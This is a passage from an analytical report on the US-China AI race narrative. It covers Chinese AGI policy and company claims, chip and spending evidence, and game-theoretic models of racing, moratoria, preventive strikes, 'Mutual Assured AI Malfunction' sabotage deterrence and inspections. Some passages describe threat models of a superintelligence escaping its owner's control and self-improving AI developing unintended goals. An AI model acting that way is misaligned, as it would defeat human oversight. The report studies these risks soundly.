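Military contractors also gained. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page ad in the Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War."

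However, people can also invest in line with what they already believe. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays on the race with China before he launched a hedge fund that invests largely in energy, chips and data centres, so the fund doesn't show that he wrote them to make money. Some of the people who shaped the policy also worked outside the industry. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, two think tanks that influenced the Biden administration. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder, and including it in the story counts in Transformer's favour.

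No single commercial interest could have produced the whole story of an AI race, because the companies that told it wanted incompatible things. The chip controls cost Nvidia a great deal of business, and it responded with its own account of how America could win. The government also had its own reasons. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that the idea comes largely from state actors and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, since American officials are also "US-associated actors". But Transformer's headline is too simple, because parts of the government were eager to adopt the idea that Silicon Valley promoted.

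### Could the warnings be right anyway?

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. The claim of a missile gap was false, but it grew out of a real Soviet missile, so each claim about China needs checking separately, whoever makes it.

Several of the claims behind the idea of a race hold up well. According to American Affairs, China is the only country besides the United States that can realistically compete at the frontier of AI, and its desire for international leadership in AI is "beyond dispute". China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous one, and aims to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". The 2017 plan and the PLA's response to AlphaGo showed that China's military interest in AI is also real. Even Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), which calls the race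 "more a convenient fiction" than a real conflict, reports that most experts thought China was at most a couple of years behind and catching up.

American Affairs adds that Americans may be focused on the wrong contest. They judge China by its best models and its progress toward AGI, while China concentrates on cheap, good-enough products and on getting AI into factories. China became an industrial competitor to the United States in much the same way. In the magazine's view, the United States should compete, but should first understand what the competition is about.

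These are all good reasons for concern, but they support only the electricity claim. They suggest that the United States could lose markets, military advantages and influence. None of them shows that China is racing to build superintelligence, or that the first country to build it would rule the others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls only the story about superintelligence and lasting dominance a "fiction", so he and the people who worry about China's industrial and military progress could both be right, though each side's slogans make this hard to see.

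Concern about the PLA is enough to justify restricting some chip sales, whatever one thinks about AGI, but it isn't enough to justify a Manhattan Project for AGI. It would justify blocking state safety laws only if those laws would slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, and the campaigns against the laws mostly asserted this without showing it.

Treating every kind of competition as a single race can also make rivals more likely to race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its action plan. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

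## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

American officials usually treat the answer as obvious. In June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." In another clip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was second and "trailing substantially". Both men were talking about who is ahead and what America must do, and neither offered evidence about what China is trying to build.

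### Signs of a race

A government racing to build superintelligence would make it, or at least AGI, an explicit goal for the officials responsible. It would spend heavily on that goal, concentrate its best chips in a few very large clusters and keep its most advanced work secret. It would also take risks it would normally refuse, because finishing second would seem worse.

Among these signs, money and chips are stronger evidence than speeches, which are easy to make and may be meant for a foreign audience. Money and chips are harder to fake, and a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide. But a government that wants to race and can't get the chips will look much like one that doesn't want to race, which complicates nearly all the evidence about China.

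"China" can also refer to several actors. Party leaders, provincial governments and the heads of AI companies have different aims, so one could be racing while the others are not.

### What the government says it wants

In August 2025, a month after the Trump administration published its plan for winning the race, China's State Council released a policy called "AI Plus". According to American Affairs, it mentions neither the United States nor competition. The policy set targets of 70 per cent AI integration in six key areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It is hard to say what 70 per cent integration would look like, but later instructions were more concrete. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies called for a thousand industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in manufacturing. The government also wants every schoolchild to be AI-literate by 2030, and nearly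 half of China's provinces and municipalities have binding plans for AI in education, according to *Inside China’s drive to build an AI-native generation*, a Reuters investigation published in The Business Times.

Official references to AGI are harder to interpret, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo first used it in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", the party newspaper People's Daily then explained that the term meant AI that can do many tasks, as opposed to specialised AI. The debate also says that the industry ministry made it a funding area alongside the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces, for projects that planned data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors.

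The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026, is less ambiguous. It encourages researchers to "explore pathways toward" AGI, and the next sentence uses a different term for general-purpose models. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, concludes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan's term for AGI can no longer safely be read as "general-purpose AI". That seems right, but "explore" is much weaker than the plan's language on industrial uses of AI, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

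China's leaders have heard the case for AGI directly. In April 2025, Professor Zheng Nanning briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi. Zheng thinks AGI will consist of machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Xi himself focused on independence from foreign technology, urging a nationwide mobilisation for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*.

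The government has continued to promote cooperation abroad. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no major Western democracy, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that month's World AI Conference. Xi told the conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries. This doesn't rule out a race, because China could share today's AI widely while keeping a better system at home. But cooperation also creates foreign customers for Chinese technology, which is reason enough to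 promote it even if China isn't racing.

### The 2017 plan's targets for 2025

The State Council wanted China to lead the world in some technologies and uses of AI by 2025, the end of the second stage of its 2017 plan. This goal is fairly easy to achieve because it covers only some of them. China has a good claim to lead in robot hardware, where Graylin calls its advantage "real, durable, and underestimated in Washington", though he finds the robots' software much weaker. It has a weaker claim in the general ability of its best models. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones.

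The State Council also wanted an AI industry worth over 400 billion renminbi and related industries worth over 5 trillion, but these targets don't measure progress towards AGI. Judging whether China met them would require official totals based on the plan's own definitions. The total for related industries could vary widely depending on, for example, how much of the price of a car with driver assistance counts as AI.

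### Which companies want AGI?

Several Chinese companies are much more explicit than their government. ChinaTalk had collected these statements by April 2025:

| Company | What its head or founder said |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "Our destination is AGI" |
| Moonshot AI | AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | The company does AGI research "around superintelligence and superalignment" and aims to lead the world |
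| Alibaba | AGI is the company's ultimate goal |
| MiniMax | The road to AGI is like the Long March |
| Baidu | Today's most powerful AI is far from AGI |

Only Zhipu's statement mentions superintelligence. ("Superalignment" means making AI that is smarter than people do what people want.) Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as AI that can perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He reasoned that it would create the world's largest industry, since wages make up half of world GDP. Wu was forecasting sales, and the AGI he described is less capable than AGI as defined in this report. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally understood AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

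The term "AGI" is also good for business. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, discussed his vision of AGI in an interview just before the company went public. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by advertising itself as "all about bubbles".

Chinese developers' work may be more informative than the terms they use for it. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers widely regard as purely commercial, said that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed in 2025 that its system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. By Qian's account, both are attempting what American laboratories call recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but neither used the term. These are the developers' own claims, and a large share of AI-written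 code doesn't show that AI is making the important research decisions. Still, self-improvement is the process that might make a small lead decisive, so a government could make some progress in a race to superintelligence without announcing that it had entered one.

The companies have since become more open about it. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

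Many Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a slower route. Zhang Peng describes it as a loop. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images and can predict what will happen in the physical world. They then give it a body, let it act, and use the results to retrain it. Developers can test thousands of software changes overnight, but testing a robot takes longer because it has to carry out each action physically. Someone who believed this theory would worry less about a rival a few months ahead in software. The theory also suits a country with many factories and too few chips, and Qian suspects that this helps explain its popularity.

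### Money

The largest sum cited in ChinaTalk's debate is 1 trillion renminbi ($140 billion) over five years, through a Bank of China programme dating from January 2025. That is $28 billion a year for chips, data, robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI models. The backers of the American Stargate project intended to spend about $100 billion a year on data centres alone. China has a separate national AI fund of 60 billion renminbi ($8.2 billion), according to American Affairs.

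Alibaba committed $52.4 billion over three years, the largest investment in AI infrastructure ever made by a private Chinese company. That is about $17.5 billion a year, a third of what Google spent in 2024 and less than a quarter of what Amazon spent. Private investors were cautious too. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu had called believers in AGI "delusional", and in February 2025 he said only that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

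These figures date from early 2025. Zhipu has since listed its shares, and the state has acquired part of DeepSeek, whose valuation now partly reflects an expectation of state support, according to Graylin. The comparison of government budgets is also limited evidence. Washington has no superintelligence programme either, because American companies are paying for the attempt. If that counts as an American race, the fair comparison is between American and Chinese companies, and the gap between them was very large.

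Local spending suggests that officials value industrial uses of AI more than open-source releases. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays a company 1 million renminbi for making a model open source. It pays five times as much for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

### Scattered chips

Training the most capable models requires many chips working together. ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed out that China had added an estimated million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000. But the Skeptic said these chips were spread over many smaller sites, where they often sat idle. The Believer replied that Chinese companies would build big clusters if American export controls let them buy better chips.

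Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province with cheap hydroelectric power, shows how thinly China spreads its chips. Its more than fifty data centres together have about as much AI computing power as 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an average of fewer than a thousand per centre. According to American Affairs, the province's total is roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk's xAI controls at one site in Memphis.

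Chinese companies are also short of good chips. Engineers at the Shanghai conference said that Huawei's processors were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still trained frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they reached through partners abroad. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more of its weaker chips. Its Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 of them, about a twelfth of the number in a 100,000-chip cluster. Paul Triolo expects the first users to be Huawei itself, telecom operators, state-backed clouds and laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment. If he is right, the first users will not include most of the companies that talk about AGI.

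Beijing's import restrictions are stronger evidence. In autumn 2026 they were holding up about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips in Hong Kong, enough for six clusters of 100,000. A government that expected a lead of a few months to decide who dominates the world would surely have let them in. Keeping them out makes sense if Beijing expects a long contest and fears depending on its rival.

### Secrecy

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that neither China nor the United States yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Unlike most American companies, Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent discussed where AI was heading at AGI-Next, a summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University. A popular technology account then published the transcript, according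 to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

The absence of visible secrecy is only modest evidence against a secret programme, since public laboratories would look the same if the programme were well hidden. But China's best-known developers would be an odd choice for such a programme, because they train models on rented chips in other countries, and the chips' owners or a foreign government could cut off their access.

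This openness may not last. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, and had met with technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to models, including some not yet released. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. He thinks they may not have heard about the plans yet, officials may disagree, or the restrictions may be narrow. Such controls would not by themselves show that China is racing to build superintelligence, because a government might also impose them just to protect a valuable industry.

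### Willingness to accept risk

Chinese regulators have been willing to slow companies down. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public. But the regulators' main concern is politically sensitive content, and a company can satisfy them on that while taking large risks with a self-improving system. Graylin found that laboratories treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules and gave little priority to the danger of losing control of AI. Several people told him that laboratories short of chips were more likely to cut corners on testing. They may well be right, but they had an interest in saying so because they were arguing for more chips.

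The party has begun to discuss the larger dangers of AI. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers understood the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The article didn't call for slowing AI development.

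A few weeks later, Gao Wen, who sits on the state's AI advisory committee and once briefed Xi on AI, argued against slowing down. He said that development came first and that fears alone did not justify restrictions, according to the Russian news site Sia.ru, which cites the South China Morning Post. He made an exception for systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. That exception is hard to reconcile with an all-out race, because it would cover the systems a racing country would most want to build.

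### Hidden, changing or undecided?

The evidence supports two main readings. On the first, Beijing wants to use AI throughout the economy and stop depending on foreigners for it, but isn't sprinting towards superintelligence. ChinaTalk gave the Skeptic in its debate the stronger case, especially about the government, because it found no central AGI project and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, but it cites that debate, so the two are not entirely independent. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers are racing on other measures of progress, partly because of their constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

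This reading explains AI Plus, the scattered chips and the H200s in Hong Kong. It is harder to reconcile with events since ChinaTalk's debate, such as the state's stake in DeepSeek, the possible restrictions on unreleased models and the mention of AGI in the five-year plan. Its proponents also tend to treat low spending as a choice, though the chip shortage may explain some of it.

On the second reading, China's real intentions are hidden or changing. Hidden intentions would explain the calm official language, but they could explain any official language, and nobody has produced evidence of a secret programme. They also would not explain why Beijing would turn away chips that such a programme would need. The argument that China's intentions are changing is much stronger. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious", with ideas from scientists gradually reaching the leadership. American Affairs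 also says there are new reasons to think that officials take superintelligence seriously, but its source is Qian's article.

Pursuing wide use of AI may also be a way of pursuing AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers who hope that putting AI to work across a whole city will produce AGI, because the system would learn from everything people do there. On that theory, AI Plus could be a step towards AGI. But spreading AI through factories and government offices takes years, so it would be a strange strategy for winning a race that could be decided in months.

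American Affairs suggests that the central government hasn't chosen a single approach and is letting several proceed at once. This explanation fits the evidence best. Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI as fast as their chips allow. The state tolerates and sometimes supports them, but through 2026 it put most of its effort into wider use of AI and self-reliance.

ChinaTalk proposed watching for a radical concentration of resources together with a new tone in public statements. The concentration of resources would be more convincing, particularly if Beijing let in the waiting H200s and sent them to two or three laboratories that then stopped publishing. The clearest test may come when China has enough good chips of its own. Graylin cites projections in the US Congress that Chinese companies could make a chip equal to the H200 in 2028. If Beijing then gathers those chips into a few giant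 clusters for AGI research, the shortage probably held it back. If it keeps spreading them among provinces, factories and telecom companies, it probably meant what it said about wide use.

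## If the first to superintelligence could dominate, should a state race?

Even if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, a state able to race might still be wrong to do so. Racing could destroy the winner, provoke an attack before anyone wins, or push a rival into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Racing here means putting speed ahead of other aims, including safety, to get superintelligence before anyone else. A state can compete hard over chips, exports and industrial AI without racing in this sense.

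### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

A state that loses an ordinary arms race can usually try again, but Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a state that lost the race to superintelligence to a dictatorship could not. The dictator would no longer face the usual threats, because robot soldiers and police would never mutiny and AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Aschenbrenner says he fears this because he doesn't know what the right values are, and a permanent dictatorship would leave no way to correct mistakes.

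He also thinks a country must hurry now so that it has enough of a lead to take time for safety later. Developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or divert much of their computing power to making AI reliable. A country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would rush on for fear of being overtaken.

Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand what the winner stood to gain, and would expect its rival to cheat. He would rather have the United States and its allies win and then impose rules on everyone else. His model is Washington's offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for limits on the spread of weapons.

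*Against racing to AGI* rejects his conclusion but adds two points in its favour. Safe AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, in which case slower development would slow safety research too.

A lead helps safety only if the government is willing to use it to slow down, which weakens the argument for racing to gain time. A six-month pause would use up most or all of the four to seven months by which Chinese open models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks in 2026. A government that believed a few months could decide who dominates the world would be the least likely to give them up.

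*Against racing to AGI* makes a related point using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, development is safe as long as the most capable system stays within the range that people know how to control. Tests can show that the next system will fall outside that range, but this helps little if the developer can't stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

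*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises doubts about what would happen if the United States won the race. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack first, that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would want a safety regime. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also serve an American dictator.

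### A worked example

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how these arguments fit together. Suppose two equally capable states must each choose whether to race or hold back. In this illustration, winning alone is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and if both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 5 on average. The table shows one state's results.

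| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 10 | 5 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 10 instead of 6, and if the rival races, it yields 5 instead of 0. Both states therefore race and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind when he dismisses treaties.

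Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster, such as losing control of a superintelligence, that is worth −100 to both sides. A state that races alone can then expect

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is less than 6 once p is above 4/110, or about 3.6 per cent. Above that level, a state whose rival holds back does better to hold back too. With a 5 per cent risk, the table becomes:

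| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −5 |
| Race | 4.5 | −0.25 |

If the rival races anyway, a state that holds back still faces the danger and gives up its chance of winning, so racing is still the better reply. Each state now wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both states would be content to hold back, but each needs to be confident that the other will.

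The more dangerous both sides think racing is, the less they have to trust each other to hold back. If the risk is 5 per cent, a state should hold back only if it is at least 76 per cent sure that its rival will too. At 10 per cent, it needs to be only 39 per cent sure.

Aschenbrenner might object that losing to a dictatorship would be far worse than 0. If losing is worth −50, a race between equals is worth −20. The 3.6 per cent threshold stays the same, because a state whose rival holds back is in no danger of losing. But with a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the state must be 79 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, up from 39 per cent. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a reason to race only if Washington can't get good evidence of what China is doing; otherwise it is a reason to give up a lot to get that evidence.

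The example so far assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which is unrealistic. Either of two hurried projects can go wrong, and each pushes the other to take more risks. Suppose one racer brings a 10 per cent risk of disaster and two bring 20 per cent. If the rival races, holding back is worth −10 and racing −16. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 6 and racing −1. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, so a state doesn't need to trust its rival to hold back. The same is true if a second racer raises the risk from 10 per cent to only a little over 14.

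Nobody knows the real values. The 3.6 per cent threshold assumes that a disaster is ten times as bad as victory is good. If it is a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.4 per cent. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that the physicist Arthur Compton set a much lower limit for that risk, three in a million. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

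### Published models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main results. Competitors choose how much to invest in safety, which slows them down, and competition leads them to invest too little. Having more competitors makes this worse, and so, less obviously, does knowing more about a rival's progress. The worked example depends on the harm from a disaster exceeding the benefit of winning, which the model doesn't allow.

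Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but they argue that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating. An AI that could overwhelm the armies of great powers could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control. The owner would gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved too fast for rivals to keep up, and AI is hardest to control when it improves that fast. The few people in charge of such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy they had set out to defend.

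Even so, a government could sometimes have good reason to race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, racing halves its risk of the worst outcome. But if inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

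Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. (Their payoff table makes cooperation best whatever the rival does, apparently because they put two numbers in the wrong places.) Their conclusion holds only if both governments believe in the dangers as well as the prize, and a government can easily believe in only one. A leader who expected to control the superintelligence personally might not see concentrated power as a danger.

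*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by a less secure argument. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. To reflect the dangers, it lowers the value of a mutual race to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Racing stops being clearly better only when the paper also lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. If that advantage is attainable, the value returns to 4 and racing is again the better choice. The worked example gives a different result because it also counts the danger from a single racer. The paper also leaves out the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's dominance, and including it would strengthen the case against racing.

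*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model, according to Roussel and colleagues, though its title suggests support for Aschenbrenner. The model includes states' beliefs about the costs, when they expect AGI, and what their investments earn in the meantime. The worked example leaves out those earnings. AI companies make money from every model they release on the way to superintelligence, so stopping would lose them revenue long before anyone wins.

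### When would a moratorium be stable?

Roussel and colleagues built a model to find when a moratorium would be in a state's interest. Each state either races, which brings a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which is slower but perfectly safe. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a disaster would be, and how uncertain the contest is.

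Their formulas give definite thresholds. Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner gets everything and a small difference in speed matters a lot. If a safe victory is worth 1, the outcome depends on the cost of a disaster as follows:

| Cost of a disaster | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
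| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less. If instead the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

In the model, a state that is well ahead loses little by being careful, but the state behind may see cutting corners as its only chance of winning. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both were equally careful. If the harm from a disaster is set between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower's opinion of the danger may therefore matter more than the leader's.

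Two of the model's assumptions make pausing look especially attractive. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, at no risk. Roussel and colleagues therefore assume that enough care makes superintelligence completely safe, which is one of the main points in dispute. They also take the 15 per cent from surveys of researchers, who gave their views on bad outcomes from AI, not on how much racing adds to the risk. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

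They also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked, and the international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Public opinion supports their argument better. In one poll they cite, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

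All these models treat a country as a single person who makes one decision. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders also compete for power at home, and that winning the next election may matter more to them than a danger years away.

### Would a rival attack first?

A state can win the race only if its rivals don't stop it first. If superintelligence would give one country power over all the others, rivals have a reason to act early, since they could do nothing once the project had succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the response would also be limited. They cite a war game about AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war.

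Good security might not help. If spies can steal the leader's work, rivals can keep up, and racing gains the leader little. If spies can't steal it, rivals have more reason to attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could avoid this only in three situations, and each undermines the case for racing:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, in which case they aren't racing either.
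- It keeps the project secret, which would be very hard with huge data centres and thousands of staff.
- Its rivals expect to win themselves, in which case the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

History gives these fears some support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But both the Soviet Union and China got the bomb without such an attack.

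*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons why they might hold back again. Many officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop work that looked harmless would be extraordinarily risky. The danger of an attack would be much greater if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and might do so again if it expected to be permanently dominated. Taiwan is a more familiar source of danger. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it, so a race would give both sides another reason to fight over it.

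### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn this danger into a source of stability. They call their idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state considering a bid for superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, so none would try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. Schmidt and Wang had earlier helped to promote competition with China.

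They imagine a ladder of increasingly drastic steps:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of its models.
3. Hackers openly attack its data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Secret sabotage could be hard to recognise because training large models often goes wrong anyway. Projects would also be hard to protect. Data centres above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still bribe its staff or sabotage it during construction.

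Unlike a trust dilemma, deterrence can work on a leader who thinks losing control of AI is a fantasy. In the original game, with no risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 10 and mutual restraint is worth 6. If sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, a 40 per cent chance of sabotage reduces the expected value of racing alone to 6, the same as mutual restraint.

The threat has to be credible, however, and *Against racing to AGI* doubts that it would remain so. States with leading cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wartime. A major AI project would have strong security, and could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. If hacking stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report about the work inside. Deterrence also fails if a rival doesn't know about the threat. No state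 has publicly said which AI projects it would attack, so MAIM looks more like a proposal than a description of the present.

The threat of sabotage might also only buy time. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may eventually be able to build dangerous systems without enormous data centres, leaving no obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They want governments to use it to agree on what they would attack, put data centres far from cities and open them to each other's inspectors.

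### Checking on a rival

Inspections would also help with the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that they wouldn't have to be perfect, and the worked example supports this, since a state facing a 10 per cent risk of disaster needed to be only 39 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Satellite images can show the construction of very large data centres, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features built into chips could provide further evidence.

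Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control is so rare. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. This is easiest with a technology that looks different from civilian equipment and has little to do with the rest of the economy. They accept that AI in general does not meet these conditions, but they think a superintelligence project would.

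That seems too optimistic. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their best models to the public, and a data centre that serves customers can also run AI that does research. So an inspector would need to know both where the chips were and what they were doing. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips.

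Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. But their own plan requires states to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a site's code and report only whether the site complied, without revealing secrets. If this became possible, it would also make a moratorium easier to verify.

Rival states can cooperate on some things without trusting each other. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each gains by sharing ways to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives the example of permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because Soviet accidents threatened Americans too.

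### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the argument about racing moved from papers to politics. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

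The companies had promised evaluation, which was the easiest part for them. An evaluator can discover a danger, but this doesn't slow a company down unless the company acts on the warning. Any real slowdown still depended on competitors agreeing to it, as one would expect in a trust dilemma, and not all of them sounded willing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in August Mark Zuckerberg had written in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

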